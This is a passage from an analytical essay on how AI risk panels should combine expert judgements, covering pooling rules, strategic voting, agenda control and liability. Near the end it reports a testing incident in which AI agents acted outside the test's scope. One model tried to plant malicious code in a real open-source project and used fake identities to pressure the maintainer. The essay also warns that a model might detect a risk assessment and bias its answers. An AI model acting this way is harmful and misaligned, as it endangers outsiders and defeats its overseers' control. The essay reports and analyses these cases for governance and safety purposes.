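Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, given roles such as economist or policy analyst, estimate the probability of a basic claim. They answer in up to five rounds and see a summary of the previous round each time. The process stops early if the standard deviation of the answers falls below 10 percentage points. The final figure is a weighted mean that gives more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds. This penalises a copy that changes its answer because of a good argument, even though the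 purpose of having several rounds is to allow such changes.

Barrett and colleagues then combine the probabilities to calculate confidence in the whole argument. They tried two methods on a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. If the components are independent, multiplying the confidences gives 0.993⁷, or about 95 per cent. Adding the doubts gives 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 per cent, which is an upper limit on the total doubt even if the components are not independent. The researchers think that people could rarely be so sure of claims about the future, and that a full safety case would be harder still. Several separate arguments for the same claim might ease the requirement.

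At such high levels of confidence, it hardly matters whether a panel averages its members' confidence in each claim or in the whole case, because the doubt about the whole is close to the sum of the doubts about the claims, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. With medians, the choice can matter a lot. Suppose seven assessors judge seven claims. Each assessor has a 10 per cent doubt about a different claim and is certain of the rest, so everyone has 90 per cent confidence in the whole. Averaging claim by claim also gives about 90 per cent. But the median confidence in every claim is 100 per cent, so the panel would report certainty in a safety case that all its members doubt. A body that combines judgements on a safety case claim by claim should therefore not use the median.

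The panel must also distinguish a model's estimated risk from an assessor's confidence in the argument for that estimate. A developer may claim that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 1 per cent, and an assessor may be 90 per cent confident in that claim. The assessor would usually be more confident in a weaker claim, such as a chance below 5 per cent. The panel should therefore average its members' confidence only if they have all assessed the same claim.

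#### Language models as the panel

Lorenz and Fritz run the whole process with language models. Five simulated experts estimate a quantity, a mediator summarises their arguments without naming anyone, and the experts revise their estimates. The researchers then pool each quantity separately, using the mean for single values and the median for skewed ones. For full ranges, they give every expert's distribution equal weight. They tested the method with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 on published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, hiding one result at a time. The two models' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98.

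One of their cases shows how an unclear condition can distort a product. They repeated the ransomware study, whose briefing listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question was about the average payment from victims who pay. In both models' panels, four of the five simulated experts started instead from the product, $165,000, the average over all victims. A risk model that multiplied this by 30 per cent again would count the chance of payment twice and arrive at $49,500. The researchers found the mistake by reading the experts' reasoning. After they restated the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median at every level of AI ability. The error would have been harder to find from the final figures alone, so a panel should record its experts' steps even if it pools only their final figures.

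Discussion also made the simulated experts look more certain than they should have. Different profiles running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 points after. The gap between the two underlying models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between models are better guides to uncertainty than the final spread.

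Simulated experts could let a panel rerun its estimates whenever new evidence arrives. But Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the systems producing the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable model might detect that it was being used in a risk assessment and bias its answers. A joint body faces a further difficulty, because one of its members may have built the model that supplies the estimates.

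### Combining first or voting first

The panel could let each member compare its own estimate with the threshold and vote, instead of combining the numbers. *Scientific expertise, risk assessment, and majority voting* (Boyer-Kassem, 2016) models expert advice on risk in this way and defends majority voting on grounds of robustness. The published article, *Scientific expertise and risk aggregation* (Boyer-Kassem, 2019), instead argues that majority rule has significant drawbacks, although expert panels often use it.

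Voting on whether the risk crosses the threshold is a way of combining at the end. If all members use the same threshold and there is an odd number of them, the vote always gives the same verdict as the median of their final estimates, because the winning side includes the member with the middle estimate. In the attack example, the three experts would vote two to one for release, and their median of 0.09 gives the same verdict.

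This does make the verdict robust in one sense. Experts 1 and 2 need only be sure that the probability is below 0.2, and the panel reaches the same decision whether they put it at 0.01 or 0.19. An expert with a wildly mistaken estimate also has no more influence than any other. The drawback is that the vote ignores how far an estimate is from the threshold:

| Three estimates | Vote with a threshold of 0.2 | Mean |
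|---|---|---|
| 0.19, 0.19, 0.90 | Release, two to one | 0.43: withhold |
| 0.21, 0.21, 0.01 | Withhold, two to one | 0.14: release |

In the first row, the third expert may have made a mistake or may have found an attack that the others missed. The panel can't determine which from the vote or the mean, so it should ask the expert before deciding. If the expert can demonstrate the attack, the others will probably raise their estimates, and the two methods will then give the same verdict.

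Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Majority Judgment for Collective Beliefs and Science*, argues against counting believers if members can grade how credible a claim is. The paper recommends Majority Judgment, a rule that makes the group's grade the median of its members' grades. An AI panel could grade a risk as negligible, low, moderate, high or extreme. One round of grading would then give consistent verdicts for every threshold on the scale. But grades of low, low and extreme would still give "low", so, as with other medians, a lone warning may not affect the result.

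### When members want different limits

So far, the members have agreed on the threshold. Boyer-Kassem's model also lets them disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and the paradox then takes a new form. Suppose each lab estimates the yearly chance of a serious attack and names the highest chance it would accept, with both figures given per 10,000.

| | Estimated chance | Highest acceptable chance | Vote |
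|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 5 | 6 | Release |
| Lab B | 1 | 2 | Release |
| Lab C | 9 | 1 | Withhold |
| Panel | Median 5 | Median 2 | **Release** |

If the panel combines estimates and limits separately, it should withhold the model, because the median estimate is well above the median limit. The mean estimate, 5, is also above the mean limit, 3. Yet the labs vote two to one for release. Lab A votes for release because it tolerates a lot of risk, and lab B because it sees little, but the vote doesn't show that their reasons differ.

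The chance of an attack should be estimated separately from the decision about what chance is acceptable, because the first is a matter of fact, on which experts should have the most influence, and the second is a value judgement. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists three trade-offs behind that judgement: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safety measures should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. The paper calls regulators the most legitimate actors to set such limits. A panel of labs might therefore estimate the risk and apply a regulator's limit. If the panel has to set its own limit, it should do so in advance, as with the wording of its premises.

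#### The case for the median

One advantage of the median for setting a single numerical limit is that no other limit can beat it in a majority vote. This holds if the panel has an odd number of members and their preferences are single-peaked, so that each likes a limit less the further it is from their own. The middle member and everyone on the stricter side would oppose a laxer limit, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to a stricter limit.

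The median also doesn't depend on how the panel expresses the limit, which matters when members' limits differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose one lab would accept a catastrophe once in 1,000 years, another once in 100,000 years and a third once in a million years. The mean of the yearly probabilities is about 1 in 3,000, close to the laxest lab's limit. The mean number of years is 367,000, which gives a limit more than 120 times stricter. The median is once in 100,000 years in either case. It is also harder for a member to shift the median than the mean by misreporting.

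These arguments apply more to a limit than to an estimate of harm. A limit expresses what people are willing to accept, so it is fairer if one member's extreme view can't pull the panel's figure far from the middle. The case is weaker for an estimate because it can be wrong, and one lab may have better evidence than the other two.

The median works less well if a limit combines a probability with an amount of damage. Suppose lab A would accept a 1 per cent chance of $10 million in damage, lab B a 0.01 per cent chance of $1 billion, and lab C a 1 per cent chance of $1 billion. Taking the median of each part separately gives lab C's limit, which the other two labs consider far too lax. The panel should first fix the amount of damage and then take the median of the probabilities. If the panel splits into two blocs, the median also makes no concession to the smaller one, and it leaves out people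 who would bear the risk but have no seat on the panel.

Panel members who can't agree on one risk limit could set two. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI panel could require further safeguards before release when a risk falls between its two limits. With this middle range, the choice between combining members' probabilities at each step and combining only their final probabilities would less often decide between outright release and refusal.

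### Where to combine and what to publish

For most AI risks, a panel should discuss the steps together but combine the numbers at the end. The discussion lets members who know little about a step adopt the figures of those who know more. Each member then multiplies their own revised figures, and the panel averages the resulting distributions with equal weights, as in the study with nine experts. Combining the numbers at each step makes more sense if the steps depend on unrelated facts and a different specialist knows each one. The panel should then use only that specialist's figure for the step.

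The panel should compare the threshold with both the mean and a high percentile of the combined distribution. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. Many current risk models may give only a lower bound, because they cover a small selection of possible attacks. A mean just below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the total risk is acceptable.

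The panel should also calculate the result both ways. If the figure combined step by step and the figure combined at the end are on the same side of the threshold, the order didn't affect the decision. If they are on different sides, the panel should find out which disagreement causes the gap. In the attack example, it would ask experts 1 and 2 what kind of attack each has in mind. If the attacks differ, it should assess them separately. If the two figures are still on different sides, the panel should use the one combined at the end, provided it adopted that rule beforehand.

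With its decision, the panel should publish:

- the threshold, who set it and when;
- each member's estimates for every step, from before and after the discussion, without names if necessary;
- the combined distribution, with its mean and a high percentile;
- step probabilities that multiply to the published total, such as 0.5 and 0.29;
- the number of members whose own estimate exceeds the threshold.

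If publishing the step probabilities would help attackers, the panel could give them to a regulator and publish only the totals and the range of members' estimates. The panel could also tell the developer which safeguard would reduce the risk most. Jackson and colleagues point out that risk models can give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank the possible measures in the same order, so the labs may agree on what to fix even if they can't agree on an estimate.

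## Misreported judgements and control of the questions

So far, every lab has reported what it believes. In the original profile, lab A accepts p, q and r, lab B accepts only p, and lab C accepts only q. The premise-based procedure withholds the model because p and q each pass by two votes to one. Lab B wants the panel to release the model, so it has a reason to vote "no" on p, even though it thinks the model gives substantial help. Its vote would defeat p, and the panel would release the model.

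| Votes | p: substantial help | q: safeguards can be bypassed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs honest | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Withhold |
| Lab B votes "no" on p | Fails 1–2 | Passes 2–1 | **Release** |
| Lab C also votes "no" on q | Fails 1–2 | Fails 1–2 | **Release** |

The false votes also distort the panel's findings. In the last row, the panel tells the developer that its model gives no substantial help and that its safeguards hold, although two of the three labs believe the opposite on each point.

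### Opportunity and motive

Dietrich and List defined this kind of manipulation in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007). As before, Jᵢ is the set of propositions that lab i accepts, and F is the rule that turns the labs' sets into the panel's. Lab i can manipulate F on a proposition φ if two things hold:

- Jᵢ disagrees with F(J₁, …, Jᵢ, …, Jₙ) on φ, meaning that exactly one of the two sets contains φ;
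- Jᵢ agrees with F(J₁, …, Jᵢ*, …, Jₙ) on φ for some other consistent and complete set Jᵢ*.

In the example, φ is r, and lab B submits {¬p, ¬q, ¬r} instead of {p, ¬q, ¬r}. The definition covers only the opportunity to manipulate. Whether a lab takes that opportunity depends on what the lab wants. Manipulation can also be defined in other ways, and *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) compares three definitions.

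Dietrich and List distinguish *outcome-oriented* members, who care only whether the group's conclusion matches their own, from *reason-oriented* members, who care only whether the group's findings on the premises match their own.

If lab B is outcome-oriented, it can never lose by voting "no" on both premises, because an extra "no" can only make release more likely, however the other labs vote. If lab B is reason-oriented, a false "no" on p can only hurt it, because the vote pushes the panel's finding on p away from what lab B believes and affects no other premise. Dietrich and List prove that the premise-based procedure never gives reason-oriented members an incentive to misreport.

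They also prove that if all members are outcome-oriented and vote in the way that serves them best, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures lead to the same decision. Labs B and C vote "no" on both premises, lab A votes "yes" on both, and the panel releases the model, just as it would after a direct vote on r. The premise-based procedure then loses its advantage with dangerous models. Three labs that are right about each premise 70 per cent of the time would correctly withhold such a model 49 per cent of the time instead of 61 per cent.

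The findings would become useless too, because every lab would report either yes to both premises or no to both. A panel could look for this pattern in its records, since honest labs should sometimes accept one premise and reject the other. The pattern would not prove that anyone had lied, because some labs may be alarmed about everything or about nothing.

According to Dietrich and List, which motive a given setting produces is an empirical question. Economists often assume that people care about outcomes, while supporters of deliberative democracy expect them to care about reasons. AI companies have a financial stake in the decision, so a panel of labs should probably plan for outcome-oriented members.

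A vote on the conclusion alone is safe with both kinds of member, but not with someone whose wishes have nothing to do with their judgement. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet but doesn't want the group to conclude this, because taxes on emissions would then rise. Similarly, if lab A's own model is under review, lab A may believe p, q and r and still vote for release under any procedure. A rival may vote to withhold a model it thinks is safe.

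### Why no counting rule is safe

Dietrich and List extend the definition of manipulation to numbers in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. A member can manipulate the group's value for a quantity if a false report moves that value towards the member's own. They prove in Theorem 2 that if a rule works for every combination of consistent judgements and nobody can ever manipulate it, it must satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity.

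For yes/no questions, a lab can sometimes gain by misreporting its judgements if independence fails, meaning that the panel's verdict on r depends on more than the votes on r. In that case, there are two profiles with the same votes on r but different verdicts on it. If the first profile is changed into the second one lab at a time, the verdict on r must flip at some step, even though the lab changing its report keeps the same view on r. The panel therefore disagrees with that lab about r either just before or just after the change. If the lab's true judgements are the ones it reports when the panel disagrees with it, the lab could get the verdict it wants on r by submitting the other set.

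Monotonicity matters because without it, a lab's support for a proposition could cause the panel to reject that proposition. A lab that supported the proposition could then get it accepted by pretending to oppose it.

Theorem 3 combines this result with the impossibility theorem for linked questions. If an agenda has a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions, no rule can fully prevent manipulation and also satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. The labs' agenda contains such a set, {p, q, ¬r}, so every method the panel might choose either allows manipulation or violates one of the other conditions.

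| Method | Can a lab manipulate the decision on r? | What the panel gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate majority votes | No | Consistency |
| Premise-based | Yes | Protection on r, though not on p and q |
| Conclusion-based | No | Findings on the premises |
| Acceptance of p, q or r only if every lab agrees, otherwise of its negation | No | Neutrality: any one lab can clear a model |
| Quota above (k − 1)/k | No, if undecided questions stay open | Completeness |
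| Distance-based | Yes | Protection on r |

The quota rule no longer protects against misreported judgements once the panel derives r from its findings and adds a default, because labs can then influence the decision through their votes on p and q. Suppose again that five of nine labs accept both premises, two accept only p and two accept only q, with a quota of seven and release as the default. Both premises pass with seven votes each, so the panel derives r and withholds the model. If one of the labs that accept only p votes "no" on p, then p gets six votes and stays undecided, and the panel releases the model by default.

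Distance-based rules do better than the table suggests. Botan and Endriss (2020), in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, prove that several of them resist manipulation whenever the honest majority verdicts are consistent or the manipulated ones would be. A likely reason is that, on the lab agenda, the rule settles a contradiction by overruling the narrowest majority. A single lab can defeat p only if p passed by one vote, and then no other majority was narrower, so the rule already had as much reason to overrule p as any other verdict. Ties remain a weak point. The original profile is a three-way tie, and if the chair breaks ties in favour of withholding the model, lab B can still get it released by falsely voting "no" on p.

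A panel can at least stop labs from changing the verdict on one topic, such as one model, by misreporting their views on another. It can use a rule with *agenda separability*, which means that the group's verdicts on one set of questions don't depend on members' views about a logically unrelated set. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, prove that the rule that minimises total disagreement with the members has this property. A rule that minimises the largest disagreement with any one member does not. The protection disappears if a further question links the topics, such as whether the total risk from all threats is acceptable.

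### Exaggerated estimates

The choice of rule makes a large difference when the panel estimates a single number. Suppose the panel withholds a model if its combined estimate of the yearly chance of a serious attack is above 6 per cent.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimates | 2% | 4% | 9% | 5%: release | 4%: release |
| Lab C exaggerates | 2% | 4% | 15% | **7%: withhold** | 4%: release |

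Under averaging, lab C gets the result it wants by reporting 15 per cent. Labs A and B could respond with lower figures and lab C with a still higher one, until the average no longer reflected anyone's real estimate. Under the median, lab C gains nothing by exaggerating, because its estimate is already above the middle one. It could change the median only by reporting less than 4 per cent, which would move the result further from its own estimate.

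This protection doesn't extend to a product of several medians. In the earlier example with two attack steps, the medians multiply to 0.25, above the limit of 0.2, though expert 1 puts the whole attack at only 0.09. The other two experts estimate the first step at 0.1 and 0.5, so expert 1 can lower that step's median from 0.5 to 0.18 by reporting 0.18 instead of 0.9. The product then becomes 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09, which matches expert 1's own estimate for the whole attack.

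Choosing a single central point for all the quantities at once doesn't solve the problem either. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance from the members' points. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) shows that a voter can sometimes gain a lot by misreporting under this rule. It also warns of a vicious circle that leads strategic voters to ignore all but the most polarised dimension.

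Probabilities have a similar limit. Averaging gives coherent probabilities for linked propositions, but it doesn't prevent manipulation. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) proves that no pooling rule does once the group assigns probabilities to more than one proposition and its negation, unless one member dictates the result or the group can depart from a unanimous view. A rule that nobody can manipulate must decide each proposition independently, and if it also respects unanimity, it must be a weighted average. But a member who has some of the weight, but not all of it, can shift the average towards their own view by exaggerating.

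Averaging whole distributions therefore suits experts who gain nothing from the verdict. Rival labs have more reason to compare the median of their final estimates with the threshold, after asking any lab with an outlying estimate for its evidence.

### Control of the questions

A chair who knows the members' views can change the decision without anyone misreporting. In the earlier case, q is true if attackers can bypass the safeguards with clever prompts (q₁) or by retraining the model (q₂). Suppose lab A thinks only clever prompts work, lab C thinks only retraining works, and lab B thinks neither does. These views fit the original profile.

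| Questions put to the vote | Results | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | p passes 2–1; q passes 2–1 | Withhold |
| p, q₁ and q₂ | p passes 2–1; q₁ and q₂ each fail 1–2 | Release |
| "p and q" as one question | Fails 1–2 | Release |

A chair who wants the model released can split q or merge it with p, and one who wants it withheld can leave the two premises as they are. If the panel rules on the questions in sequence, the chair can also choose the result by setting their order.

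If a premise's parts are joined by "or", splitting it can only turn a majority's yes into a no, because everyone who accepts a part also accepts the whole. If the parts are joined by "and", splitting can only turn a no into a yes. Members can therefore see whom a proposed split might help before they know how anyone will vote.

*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. The chair instead asks the board whether the economy will grow and whether growth would raise prices. A different majority says yes to each question, and the two answers together imply that prices will rise.

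Dietrich then works out which rules would prevent this. The rules must give complete and consistent verdicts on every agenda the chair is allowed to set.

| Protection | What the chair can't reverse by changing the agenda | Rules that provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A verdict on a proposition that appears on both agendas | Those that decide each proposition independently and stay coherent when the chair adds questions |
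| Full | Also any verdict that the panel's answers imply | With more than one question, only dictatorship or a verdict that never changes |
| Focal | Any verdict, stated or implied, that every member supports | Those that always adopt some member's whole set of views |

The result for focal protection also assumes that the group adopts any set of views that all its members share.

In the lab panel's example, the chair reverses verdicts that the panel's other answers imply. Only full protection would prevent this, and no acceptable rule provides it. The panel can get basic protection for p, q and r by accepting each of them only unanimously, but this again lets any one lab clear a model. This solution also fails if the chair can add questions that link the propositions more tightly.

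On almost every agenda, including the labs', only dictatorship provides both basic and focal protection. The exceptions are agendas with at most two questions and agendas on which every question concerns a level on one scale. The second exception is another reason to write questions about levels on a single scale where possible. On other agendas, the panel has to limit the chair's power to choose the questions.

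### Safeguards outside the voting rule

The first safeguard is *recusal*, in which a lab steps aside when the panel reviews its own model. The oil-company example supports it, since no way of counting votes can correct for a member who wants a result regardless of the facts. That argument concerns motives and doesn't show how much recusal would improve decisions. Recusal also leaves a panel of three with two votes, and in the original profile the other two labs are tied on at least one premise whichever lab steps aside. It removes the member with the most to gain from release, but the remaining labs are the developer's competitors and may gain from delay.

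Independent assessors deal with both problems. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that manipulation is a concern when members compete for their own ends, but not when experts give their opinions and the verdict doesn't affect them. Steel makers with a stake in the result, for example, packed a safety association's vote against plastic conduit. But assessors are independent only if the verdict really doesn't affect them. An assessor who depends on the labs for future work may care about the result almost as much as the labs do, so the labs should not choose or pay their own assessors case by case.

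If labs do vote, signed reasons could make them care more about the premises, and the premise-based procedure is safe from misreporting when members have that motive. Dietrich and List mention that findings can matter to members because they set precedents. A lab that falsely denied that a rival's model gives substantial help would have to explain its test results, and others could quote the explanation when a similar model came up. Whether this concern would outweigh the value of a release is uncertain, and a lab might also lie to create a useful precedent. The case for signed reasons rests on argument rather than evidence, but the panel could test it by comparing signed findings with the labs' internal test results.

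Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019), in *Strategyproof Judgment Aggregation under Partial Information*, prove that withholding a negligible amount of information about other members' views can make the premise-based procedure safe from manipulation. Their result can't cover a lab that cares only about the decision, because a false "no" never leaves such a lab worse off.

Secrecy can deter a lab that also cares about the findings. Suppose lab B values the right finding on p at 1 and its preferred decision at v. Its vote on p matters only if the other two labs split. A false "no" then certainly costs it the finding, but changes the decision only if q passes. The false vote is worthwhile if

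v × P(q passes) > 1.

Lab B must think that q has a better than even chance of passing if v is 2, but a chance just above 10 per cent is enough if v is 10. Secrecy is therefore least effective on the labs with the most at stake.

Experiments support this, though they involve ordinary elections without linked premises. *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2018) reports that laboratory participants vote more strategically when they know more about others' preferences and actions. It also cites a study of US primaries in which only about 13 per cent of voters were obviously strategic. Many people evidently vote honestly even when they could do otherwise, but a company with a product at stake has more reason to vote strategically than a voter in a primary.

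A panel can use both secret votes and signed reasons, at different times. Each lab submits its findings and reasons under seal before any discussion, and the panel publishes them together after the decision. A lab that changes a finding after the discussion explains why. The labs may still guess one another's views from published safety reports, so the seal gives only partial protection.

Finally, the panel should fix its questions, their order and the connection rule before the test results arrive. The chair of the central bank could choose the right pair of questions only by already knowing the members' views. That reasoning supports this safeguard, and Dietrich's theorems show that a better voting rule can't replace it. A chair who can predict how each lab will vote could still choose questions to get a particular verdict, so someone without a stake in the models should write the questions.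 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could influence the verdicts of their planned standards body through its benchmarks, even if outsiders cast all the votes.

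## Judging who is responsible for a harm

Suppose a model has harmed someone, and regulators from five countries must decide together whether its developer is liable. Under a simple version of negligence law, the developer is liable if and only if it owed that person a duty of care, it breached the duty, and the breach caused the harm. These three elements are the premises, and liability is the conclusion.

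| | Duty | Breach | Causation | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Regulator 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Regulator 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Regulator 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 4–1 | yes, 4–1 | yes, 4–1 | **no, 3–2** |

Each element passes easily, yet most of the regulators would clear the developer. The outcome again depends on the procedure:

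| Procedure | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Vote on the elements | Liable |
| Vote on liability | Not liable |
| Quota of four votes out of five | All three elements pass, so liability follows |
| Unanimity | Nothing established, so not liable if the injured person has the burden of proof |
| Least total disagreement | Liable, because the vote on liability was the closest |

The objection from probability is stronger here than it was with two premises. A regulator who thinks the three elements are independent and each 70 per cent likely should put the probability that all three are true at only 34 per cent.

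The wording of the elements can also decide the case. A regulator who finds no duty may refuse to say whether the developer breached it, and one who finds no breach may refuse to say what the breach caused. If regulators 3 and 4 abstain in this way, causation gets only two votes out of five. The panel can avoid this by asking whether the developer took less care than a duty would have required, and whether taking the care that the injured person describes would have prevented the harm. Every regulator can answer those questions, whatever they think about the other elements.

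### How courts with several judges handle split reasons

The US Supreme Court faced a split of this kind in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Oreste Fulminante, in prison for another crime, had told a fellow inmate that he had committed a murder. The inmate was a paid FBI informant who had offered to protect him from other prisoners. After his conviction, Arizona's highest court ordered a new trial. Fulminante was entitled to one if the informant had coerced the confession, unless using a coerced confession can be a harmless error and was harmless in this case.

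| Justices | Coerced? | Can the error ever be harmless? | Harmless here? | Result of their own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | New trial |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | Conviction stands |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | Conviction stands |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | Conviction stands |
| Souter | no | yes | no view | Conviction stands |
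| Majority | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 5–3 | **Conviction stands, 5–4** |

On their own reasoning, five justices would have let the conviction stand, but the majorities on the three questions required a new trial. Justice Kennedy did not think the informant had coerced the confession, but he accepted the majority's finding of coercion to give the Arizona court a clear mandate. This provided the fifth vote for a new trial, so in effect he chose the voting procedure for the whole court.

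The Court decided *National Mutual v. Tidewater* (1949) the other way. An insurance company from the District of Columbia had sued a Virginia company in a federal court. The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, and Congress had extended this to residents of the District. Three justices thought the District was not a state but that Congress could use another of its powers to let the case go ahead. Two justices rejected that argument but thought the District counted as a state. The other four rejected both arguments. The insurer won by five votes to four, although the justices rejected the first argument by six to three and the second by seven to two.

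*Tidewater* illustrates the main argument for voting on issues, which is that other courts need to know the reasons for a decision. Later courts knew that companies from the District could sue, but a majority of the justices had rejected each reason for letting them. *Rowing Against the Tidewater* (1992), by David Post and Steven Salop, argues for issue voting.

The main argument for voting on the outcome is fairness to the parties. A developer has good reason to object to a fine that most of its judges think it doesn't deserve. Outcome voting also means judges don't need to agree on a list of issues, and the choice of list can affect the result. Rogers reports that most US justices have voted this way.

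Kornhauser and Sager's metavote, in which judges choose the procedure for each case, would let a court use issue voting when guidance matters most and outcome voting when fairness to the parties does. But the judges may already know which result each procedure would give, and if they care only about the outcome, a metavote will always give the same result as an outcome vote. For example, if each of the five regulators supports the procedure that leads to their own conclusion, the three who would clear the developer will choose a vote on liability.

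According to Mongin, legal scholars have not found a clear-cut solution. For AI, there is a good case for deciding liability element by element, because there are few precedents and developers need to know their duties. The panel could then vote separately on the penalty, which might also require a serious breach. The panel could consistently find the developer liable without fining it, so regulators who doubt its liability would still have a say over the punishment.

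### When several parties may be responsible

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much harder the questions become with more than one party. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven AI models. In 10 runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

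Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a similar account of the set-up. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its generally released models were off. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes an early statement in which Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely. The Record reports that this and similar incidents have raised questions about liability.

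AISI found no harm, so a panel would have no damage to compensate. But suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged users' computers. The panel would then have two main parties to consider, because AISI was both the tester and the deployer (the organisation that put the model to use).

| Element | Developer (Anthropic) | Tester and deployer (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did it owe outsiders care when it supplied a model for testing without the usual safeguards? | Did it owe care to anyone the agents could reach online? |
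| Breach | Did its training of the model, or its warnings to the tester, fall below a reasonable standard? | Did the internet access, monitoring or instructions fall below a reasonable standard? |
| Causation | Would better training or warnings have prevented the harm? | Would tighter controls or clearer instructions have prevented it? |

AISI's report lists several factors that bear on the right-hand column. The monitoring was not designed for real-time use. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description implied that the challenge could not be solved within the intended scope, but agents sometimes went beyond the scope even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI says open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice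 in such tests, but that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. A panel would have to decide whether following common practice was a sufficient standard of care.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about the model. The AISI researchers took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four added facts, the model usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

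This result is relevant to causation for both parties. It suggests that an explicit instruction would usually have prevented the attack. But the instruction appeared in a summary alongside 16 other additions, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a line in the original task description would have had.

The evidence about a breach by the developer is less direct. Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated more often than the other models did. However, six of the seven models in one comparison frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. A regulator could take this as a sign that Anthropic's training was no worse than the industry standard, or that the standard is too low. Järviniemi and colleagues add that detailed information about the training process would be needed to tell whether training explains the gap between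 what the model said and what it did. A joint panel would therefore need the power to obtain that information from the developer.

Both parties could be liable for the same harm, so the two columns are compatible. If better training would have prevented the harm, and so would tighter controls, then the lack of each was a cause. AISI (2026) similarly says that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave, and it also investigates why the model behaved as it did.

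#### Dividing the blame

The members of a panel can all agree that someone is responsible for a harm, and the panel can still clear every party. Suppose a commercial model causes harm, and three regulators each divide responsibility among its developer, its deployer and an outside tester.

| | Developer | Deployer | Tester | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Regulator 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
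| Regulator 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | **30%** |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

If the panel votes on whether each party was mainly responsible, it clears all three by two votes to one, although every regulator thinks one of them was. If it takes the median share of responsibility for each party, the shares add up to only 30 per cent. Averages always add up to 100 per cent, but a regulator can shift them by exaggerating, perhaps to protect a company from its own country.

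The panel should first decide whether the parties together owe the injured person compensation, and only then divide the cost. Many legal systems have a rule for this, *joint and several liability*, which lets the injured person collect the full amount from any one liable party without waiting for the regulators to agree on each party's share. The liable parties then settle the shares among themselves.

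Sometimes the total responsibility is less than the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses cases such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, in which individuals are responsible but leading theories don't assign them enough responsibility to account for all the damage. An AI accident could be similar if several organisations each made a small and understandable mistake. The panel would then have to choose between leaving part of the loss with the injured person and making someone pay for more than their share of the blame.

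### Whether the panel itself can be responsible

If the panel's verdict is wrong, someone may have to answer for the mistake. On the panel of five, voting on each element makes the developer liable although three regulators disagree, but regulators 1 and 2 believed in the verdict and can defend it. On a panel of three in which each regulator rejects a different element, every element passes by two votes to one, so the panel finds the developer liable although no regulator believes it is.

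Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, distinguish two problems. Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands" is that when several people bring about a result together, it is often very hard to say who is responsible. Pettit's "problem of no hands" is that a group may be responsible for something even though none of its members is.

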